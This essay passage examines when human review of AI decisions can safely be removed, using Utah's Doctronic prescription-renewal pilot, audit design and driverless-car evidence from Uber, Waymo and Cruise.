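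A model can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures on simple text tasks, nearly all by small models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have passed all 42. Reviewers also can't rely on models to express doubt when they are wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent.

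The auditors should score the order the pharmacy received. If the AI logged that it checked the patient's potassium, the auditors can look up whether it opened the test result.

### Who carries out the audit

Dropping review could save the clinic up to $12 per renewal, or $120,000 a month on 10,000 renewals. The AI's supplier also gains if its product passes. Either could choose a lenient auditor, set easy test cases or hide a failed audit, and none of this would appear in the final statistics. It would be safer if someone with nothing to gain from a pass, such as the clinic's liability insurer, chose the auditor and the test cases. Publishing the audit plan in advance would make a failed audit harder to hide.

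An independent auditor also needs enough access to draw cases at random from real use, instead of relying on a sample picked by the supplier. For each decision, the auditor has to know which version of the AI made it and see the information the AI had at the time.

Most public safety data on AI models come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and Gray Swan created its tracker partly to provide an independent source. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest developers lacked independent oversight.

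New rules will change this somewhat. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported.

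These audits examine developers' safety practices, not whether an AI is competent at a particular decision. A developer could pass every one of them while its model routinely overlooked spironolactone, because the auditors would have no reason to test prescription renewals. Badagi and colleagues, of the consultancy Thoughtworks, similarly argue that general test scores can help a company choose a model but can't show that it is ready for that company's cases. Unless a medical regulator steps in, the clinic has to arrange its own test of how the model handles renewals.

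### The comparison with human professionals

Supporters of automation can reply that nobody holds people to this standard. Physicians qualify after a limited number of exam questions and supervised cases, without having to prove an error rate below 0.4 percent. They also get tired, fall behind current knowledge and take more care when an examiner is watching.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. Kelly and colleagues gave the original question in each group to four people, who had only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers then removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models were on a single try. Each person answered each question only once, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than AI.

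An exam for people works partly because examiners can assume that someone who calculates a difficult dose can also read the label on a bottle. In Kelly and colleagues' initial set of questions, people did worst on mathematics and following procedures (76 percent) and best on looking at pictures (84 percent). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98 percent on mathematics and procedures and 83 percent on pictures. An exam that leaves out tasks people find easy could therefore miss the ones an AI gets wrong.

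A medical school that has followed thousands of its graduates knows how often someone who passed turned out to be dangerous. A new version of an AI has no such record, and its predecessor's record helps only to the extent that the two behave alike. Wrongly passing a person also does less damage than wrongly passing an AI, because an incompetent physician harms only that physician's patients.

In other ways, an AI is easier to examine than a physician. It can work through past requests quickly, repeat them under different conditions, and retake the whole test after every update, which no physician could do. An AI that had passed such a test on cases like the clinic's own would have provided far more direct evidence about how it handles renewals than most physicians ever do.

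The comparison with physicians supports accepting an AI on limited evidence only if the clinic also copies the safeguards that accompany a physician's exam. New physicians work under supervision before they practise alone, and patients can complain about them afterwards. Some proposals to license medical AI follow the same pattern.

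## Removing the reviewer in stages in medicine

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. At first, a physician approves every renewal. If the results are good enough, physicians check renewals afterwards instead, and finally check only a sample.

### How Utah's pilot works

The system belongs to Doctronic, which needed a waiver because Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The company got one through the state's "regulatory sandbox", which lets the state suspend certain rules for a limited time while a company tests a new product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

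To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI compares the photograph with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If its guidelines allow a renewal, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, marked as coming from an AI. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician too. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

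The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including lisinopril and spironolactone, so the patient in the clinic example could use the service. The dispensing record would probably show the second drug, but it wouldn't show the patient's potassium level. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full medical record may contain blood tests, hospital discharge notes and new diagnoses that the dispensing record lacks. It also says that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests.

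The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician's check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Published accounts of the first two phases differ from the signed text. Deseret News (2026) reported that phase one requires 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, and Nonalgorithmic also applies the figure to each group of medicines. The signed text sets the figure at 250 patients overall, but its drug list has nine classes and the Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have adopted a stricter rule later. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 percent sample, but under the signed text physicians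 check every decision for all 1,000 patients, and sampling starts in phase three.

It makes a large difference whether the state counts 250 patients in total or 250 in each of the nine classes. A total of 250, spread evenly, gives about 28 per class, and 28 renewals without an error rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. With 250 per class, error-free results would rule out rates above about 1.2 percent. Counting by class would also take at least 2,250 renewals, which may be why Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch.

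From phase two on, a prescription takes effect before any physician reviews it, and the agreement sets no deadline for that review.

### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Scaled to 1,000 requests, which is more than a small pilot could have decided by then, the published percentages give:

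| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought this right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent. When physicians didn't agree, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. These disagreements are not proven errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated none of the early disagreements it analyzed above "minor-to-moderate risk".

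The 97 percent figure favors the AI because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had read every case and objected to 9 percent of them, as the first ones did, they would have objected to some cases that the first had accepted, about 6 percent of the total. Both physicians would then have agreed with the AI in only about 85 percent of cases.

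Agreement rates also don't show how well the AI identifies the cases that need a physician. The first physician judged that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more information. The AI passed on 193 of these, or 75 percent, and proposed to renew the other 65. If only the 22 renewals that both physicians questioned count as misses, the share it caught rises to 90 percent. Either figure is more informative about safety than the 97 percent agreement rate, because an AI that renewed everything could also score well on agreement if most requests were harmless.

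Doctronic may now make the AI less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Tuning could spare patients the 87 unnecessary referrals, but only if the AI could distinguish them from the 193 that did need a physician. If it also approved a tenth of the 193, it would add about 19 doubtful renewals to the 22 that both physicians had questioned, and the results from before the change would not include these additional renewals.

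### Who decided what was correct

Doctronic's own physicians supplied the reference standard, and the company gains if the AI passes. Even independent reviewers would have faced two other problems. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask an important question, they could be misled too. They were also checking the AI's proposals, which could influence their own answers.

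The pre-launch evidence also came from the company. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2 percent of cases. Both of the company's founders were among the researchers, and the study tested new complaints, not renewals.

The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. Nonalgorithmic, relaying an investigation by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, reports 13 renewals with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. It does not give the number of renewals they reviewed. If they reviewed 600, the rate would be about 2.2 percent, more than five times the clinic's break-even error rate of 0.4 percent. However, a safety concern may be less serious than the errors assumed in the break-even calculation.

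The same report lists 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a 72 percent renewal rate unless many requests ended before the AI reached a decision, perhaps because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up. The pilot may be safe for the people it serves but help far fewer people than its supporters expect.

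A better reference standard would cost little at this scale. The state could have independent physicians decide a few hundred requests using the patients' full medical records, without seeing the AI's answers. It could mix in unlabeled renewals from ordinary clinics to measure how often human prescribers make the same mistakes.

### What the phases can detect

Even with perfect reviewers, phase one is too small to find rare, serious harm. If the AI made a life-threatening mistake once in 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 250 would be 78 percent. After another 1,000 patients in phase two, the chance of having seen none in either phase would still be about 29 percent.

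Phase three might detect even less. The service completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most 67 a month on average, so a 5 to 10 percent sample would contain three to seven a month. If the error rate rose to 5 percent, seven checks that missed no errors in the sample would have only a 30 percent chance of finding one that month. A fixed minimum, such as 100 checks a month or every renewal if there are fewer, would protect patients better while the service is small.

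Doctronic's agreement also lists measures, such as the AI's approval rate and how often it agrees with physicians, but sets no minimum scores. The state did set minimums for a second company, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91 percent nor its 97 percent would meet the first requirement, although Doctronic covers a much wider range of drugs.

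Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent would have about a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage, and one with a rate of 1.5 percent would have about a 7 percent chance of passing the second. These requirements would stop a clearly poor system, but they set no separate limit on dangerous errors.

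### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter. They had learned of the system only after it was in use. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

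The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The state's main reason was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

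The physician's review answers the board's objection only for phase one, since the pilot is meant to find out whether that physician can be removed. The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases, opposing any renewal without a physician's review at the time. The state promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, but without a required score, the board could not know what would count as consistent safety.

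The state's argument about current practice was stronger. In its May memorandum, it notes that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little attention to recent tests, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. It would be unfair to compare the AI with an ideal physician who reads everything. But the state also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets, and that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. The state therefore doesn't know what error rate the AI has to beat.

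The memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment. It also proposed stricter rules for risky drugs. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. Those on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. Such rules involve a physician at fixed intervals for the patients most likely to need one, which preserves some of what the board feared losing without requiring a review of every request.

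The state later formed a joint working group with the board. In July, however, the pilot's oversight board still consisted of five AI specialists and no doctors, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

### The pilots of October 2026

In October Utah approved three more pilots, for first prescriptions for acne, further prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, also begins with physician review and has three stages.

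An AI has to do more to write a first prescription than to renew one. With a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for some time without serious trouble. Doctronic's results are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI can diagnose a skin condition. Acne is a fairly mild condition to start with, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned about this kind of expansion. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello judged most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but observed that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

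Outside scrutiny has grown as well. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state later announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). It also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test tools and report back, KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported.

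### Eye tests, mammograms and chest X-rays

Other medical AI systems have had to meet clearer standards. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to give a result without a specialist reading the photographs. In its trial, the system met minimum values set in advance for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears).

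Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity prevent a system from making up for missed disease by doing well on the healthy majority. Utah could apply this to renewals. Doctronic's sensitivity would be the share of cases needing more information that it passed to a physician, which was 75 to 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of acceptable renewals that it approved, works out to about 88 or 89 percent. If the state had set a minimum sensitivity of 95 percent before launch, the five-month results would have fallen short, and it would have been clear what the company had to improve.

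The Swedish MASAI trial tested a smaller reduction in human review. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned women either to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read only those with the highest scores. One radiologist read the rest. This reduced the reading work, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial is therefore evidence about dropping a second reviewer, who mainly catches what the first one missed, and not about dropping the last reviewer, which would leave nobody to catch the AI's mistakes.

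The MASAI trial also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These can reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so the count doesn't depend on either one's opinion. The equivalent in Utah would be hospital admissions, for example for dangerously high potassium, in the months after a renewal.

A trial that used this measure would have to be large. Suppose 2 in 1,000 patients normally have such an admission, and the state wants to rule out a rise to 3 in 1,000. If the AI is as safe as ordinary care, the trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out that rise. At Doctronic's pace of fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, filling the AI group would take more than 30 years. A large hospital network might enroll that many in a year or two, which is one reason to involve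 University of Utah Health and Intermountain.

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays removes the radiologist from only the easiest part of the work. The software reports an X-ray by itself if it is highly confident that the image is normal, and sends every other image to a radiologist. If it reported 150 of every 1,000 X-rays, radiologists would still read the other 850. This reduces their workload only modestly, but auditors can concentrate on those 150 and look for only one kind of error, an abnormality that the software reported as normal.

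Utah could remove reviewers in a similar order. Its phases depend on the number of patients, so someone on a blood thinner and someone who uses a nasal spray for hay fever lose their reviewer on the same day. The state could instead end review for the nasal spray after a few hundred good results, and keep it for the blood thinner until it had much more evidence or a reliable way to check blood tests.

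### Licensing an AI like a physician

Utah's phases resemble a new doctor's supervised training. In 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed a licensing system for clinical AI that builds on this similarity. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in 2026, although Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether the best care will still involve physicians. A licensed AI might have to pass examinations, work under supervision, stay within a defined area of practice and face suspension for poor performance.

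Bressman told Perrone that Utah had already crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state called it. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. A licence is attractive because the developer has to keep showing that the AI deserves it, whereas after a one-off approval the regulator has to find a reason to act.

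An AI's licence would have to be much narrower than a physician's and lapse after a significant update, because good results on one task, or from one version of the AI, are weak evidence about another.

Discipline is a harder problem. The threat of suspension makes physicians careful because they fear losing their livelihood, but it can't deter an AI, so the penalties would have to reach the people who build and sell it. In Utah, it is far from certain that they would. The state has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, so the physician named on a bottle may never have seen the request. The state's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposed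 removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. At the end of August, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that capped damages and required arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. The company does carry malpractice insurance.

Another objection is that the FDA already regulates medical software in the United States and could demand evidence without a licensing system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The two systems could work together, with the FDA judging whether a product is safe enough to sell and a state board monitoring how it performs with local patients.

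### Patients who have no physician

Nicholson Price, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that a rule requiring expert oversight can deny care to people in places without experts. A village clinic with no eye specialist can't use an AI that needs a specialist's approval, even if the AI is better than anything else available there. Patients at the clinic aren't exposed to the AI's mistakes, but they also go untreated.

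Utah's figures give this argument some support. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22 percent of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and notes that a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Many of those deaths are unrelated to renewals, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

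Suppose a patient without a physician has a 10 percent chance of running out of pills for several weeks, and each such gap does $1,000 of harm on average. The expected cost of going without the service is then $100. If an unreviewed AI errs in 1 percent of renewals and each error does $5,000 of harm, its expected cost is $50. On these invented figures the patient is better off with the AI, although its error rate is more than twice the level at which the clinic would remove its better physician.

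But at the same error rate, the AI with that physician's review costs only $32. Price's argument therefore justifies removing the reviewer only where no reviewer is available or affordable. Utah's phase one physicians work remotely, so rural patients can have renewals checked without a doctor nearby. Doctronic told the state it had more than 100 physicians in Utah. If a review cost $8, as in the clinic example, the price would rise from $4 to $12, still much less than the $39 the company charges for a video visit.

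A shortage of physicians' time could change this as the service grows. Renewals make up roughly 80 percent of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Physicians couldn't read them all carefully. About three months after launch, the state still had no robust evidence of benefit. For now, the pilot should record whether each user had another way to get the prescription, because if most users already have a doctor and just find the AI quicker, the access argument doesn't apply to them.

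### Bringing the reviewer back

Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, but the agreement sets no error rate at which physicians must start reviewing again. That leaves officials to decide under pressure, when the company and its customers want to continue without review. It is safer to agree on the conditions for restoring review before removing it.

Some events should restore physician review without waiting for statistics. If a patient is seriously harmed and the AI may be responsible, physicians should review all renewals of that drug until someone finds the cause. They should also review all renewals of a drug after a new safety warning about it and, after a software update, all requests of any type on which the old and new versions disagree. Pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI and can send them back to a physician, so a sudden rise in returned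 prescriptions may reveal a problem before any patient is harmed.

To catch gradual changes, the clinic needs a numerical trigger. Suppose it handles 10,000 renewals a month without review and has physicians thoroughly check 200 at random. If the true error rate is 0.2 percent, the sample will contain three or more errors in fewer than 1 percent of months. If the rate rises to 2 percent, that will happen in about 76 percent of months. A trigger of two errors would detect the rise in 91 percent of months, but would also give a false alarm in about 6 percent of months when the rate is still 0.2 percent.

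The clinic should accept some false alarms. With the better physician, a month of unnecessary review costs about $60,000 more than it saves, while a month without review at an error rate of 2 percent means missing out on about $480,000 in net savings. Restoring review for a month also produces 10,000 more checked decisions, which would help the clinic find out whether the alarm was real.

A trigger is useful only if physicians are available to do the reviews. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews a month take 500 hours, or the time of about three full-time physicians. A clinic that has cut those jobs could keep a contract with a telehealth company, or have physicians in other departments set aside time. It could also review the most dangerous drugs first. Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval, usually for up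 to 30 days, so most patients could keep taking their medication while the clinic reorganised.

The physicians must also remain able to do the job themselves. Rotating the monthly random checks among them can keep several in practice. Switching the AI off for a day once or twice a year would test whether the staff can handle the full load.

Returning physicians would also need to know what the AI had done. Utah's agreement requires the company to log every decision, but exempts the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A physician who took over after a failure could find two years of AI renewals with no ordinary notes. The clinic should record each renewal, and the answers it was based on, in the patient's normal record from the first day.

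## Removing the driver from the car

Utah's pilot has completed fewer than 600 prescription renewals. Driverless cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so they offer far more evidence about what happens when the human is removed from a high-stakes task.

### Drivers who only watch

Most cars that can steer and brake by themselves still need a driver. In level 2 automation, the car keeps its lane and slows for traffic, while the driver, a human on the loop, has to watch the road constantly and take over if the system fails. A driverless taxi has no such person, so it must stop safely by itself if it can't continue.

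A supervised self-driving car has both a person and a computer to prevent a crash, but both can fail at once, as they did in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash second by second.

Uber was testing a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat when, at about ten at night, a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The operator looked up about one second before impact, too late to avoid the collision, and the car hit and killed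 the woman at 39 miles per hour. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB found that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Uber's engineers had limited the system's emergency braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to step in. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with theirs. In a simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

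The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. As with other monitoring tasks, people watch less carefully when failures are rare, and the NTSB points out that supervisors therefore tend to pay less attention to better systems. This can lead a driver to stop watching long before the car is good enough to drive unsupervised.

Uber had also removed a safeguard about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In less than a year, those few checks found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones.

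When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in each car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also let the car brake to soften a crash it couldn't prevent.

### California's permits

California makes companies remove the driver in steps. They must test with a trained driver at the wheel, then with nobody at the wheel, before they can apply to run a commercial service. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit for the first step, while only six had ever received one for the second and three for the third, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). To charge passengers, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which approved Waymo's latest request in August (CPUC, 2026).

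California now requires the maker of an ordinary car to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and the maker of a heavy truck 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The earlier rules had no minimum mileage. The company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

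The 50,000-mile minimum alone is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 15 percent chance of finishing a phase without an injury crash. The minimum may reveal a very dangerous system, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

The rules also leave room for judgement. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can revoke a permit if a car poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Manufacturers need a permit modification for certain changes, so approval of one version doesn't automatically cover every later one.

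### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes how many crashes its cars had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
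|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals, calculated from these counts, allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for mistakes in the human figures. But human drivers would match Waymo's injury crash rate only if their true rate were less than a fifth of what Waymo estimates.

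The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 93 percent fewer involving pedestrians. It had only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The figures don't assign fault, so they include cases where a human driver ran into a Waymo.

Waymo's researchers found much the same in an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 percent fewer at intersections. Those miles make up only about a fifth of the distance in the newer totals, so the advantage has held as the service has grown.

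### The human benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimated the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage figures for the areas where its taxis operate. They counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city.

The researchers also corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. They made no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons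 probably understate Waymo's advantage.

San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall advantage. It accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because the estimated rate for human drivers there is over three times that in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. Without San Francisco, the overall advantage falls to about 73 percent.

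The benchmark has limitations that more miles won't fix. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of the cities gets much snow, so the data can't show how the cars would handle a winter in Minneapolis. The benchmark also pools every software version Waymo has used, so it measures their average performance rather than the current version's.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as does the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo says there are no public data on the mileage of taxi drivers or sober drivers, which is needed to calculate their crash rates. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this problem. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

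The Verge reported two criticisms from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The first is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That probably lowers the injury rate a little, but it can't explain why the cars hit so many fewer pedestrians, or why airbag deployments fell as much as injuries. The second is that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This matters less than it seems, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars would be expected to have, not on their share of national traffic.

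Waymo chose the methods and wrote much of the research, which is a reason for caution. But anyone can check the calculations, because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes the data behind its comparisons.

### Injuries and deaths

These miles are enough to establish that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets where the taxis operate, but not yet enough to establish whether they kill fewer.

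At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would not quite rule out an equal rate, since their calculation required 275 million miles without one. All autonomous vehicle companies together had reported two deaths to NHTSA by June 2026, and the difference between two and three could easily be chance. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths and doesn't yet publish one.

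The serious-injury figures are the best substitute for data on deaths. A car with 95 percent fewer serious crashes would need an unusual fault to cause as many deaths as human drivers. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who caused them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the company was testing its own software, and a simulation can only include dangers that somebody thought to model.

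### The people who remain

Waymo's taxis have no driver, but they can contact a remote human assistant for help. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, gives the example of a car that meets confusing signs at a construction site. The assistant views the car's sensor data and might tell it to proceed slowly in the rightmost lane. The car still steers and brakes itself.

Remote assistance is a form of selective review, and it has the same weakness as sending a physician only the prescription renewals that an AI flags as difficult. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. Remote assistance also works only while the car is connected to a remote operator, so the car must be able to stop safely by itself.

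One assistant can serve many cars if the cars rarely need help. If each car needs two minutes of help every four hours, an assistant responsible for 60 cars would be busy half the time. But if a single problem made all 60 need help at once, the last would wait nearly two hours.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. They eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated the software. City officials had complained of similar problems in 2023, when stalled driverless cars blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. A stopped car can hold up an ambulance, but it won't appear in the injury figures if it injures nobody.

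California's new rules address some of this. Remote staff must meet training and licensing standards, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Companies must also report each time a car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to drive it away, and say whether several cars stopped at once. Before these rules, the DMV learned of such incidents from news reports and social media.

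### How California took permission back

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its permits in 2023. That August, days after it won approval to run paid rides around the clock in San Francisco, its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, but it chose to negotiate, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked them into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then drove on and dragged them 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV withdrew the company's permission to run driverless cars after claims that Cruise had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later closed the taxi service.

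Another driver's mistake led to the first impact, but the dragging was the car's failure. Withholding the video of the dragging was arguably worse for the regulator, which depends on companies for most of its evidence. If the regulator can't trust a company's account of one crash, it has little reason to trust the company's figures for its other crashes.

The April 2026 rules let the DMV take smaller steps. It can now limit the number of cars, their hours or the types of road they use, or require a person on board. It used these powers against Waymo within seven months.

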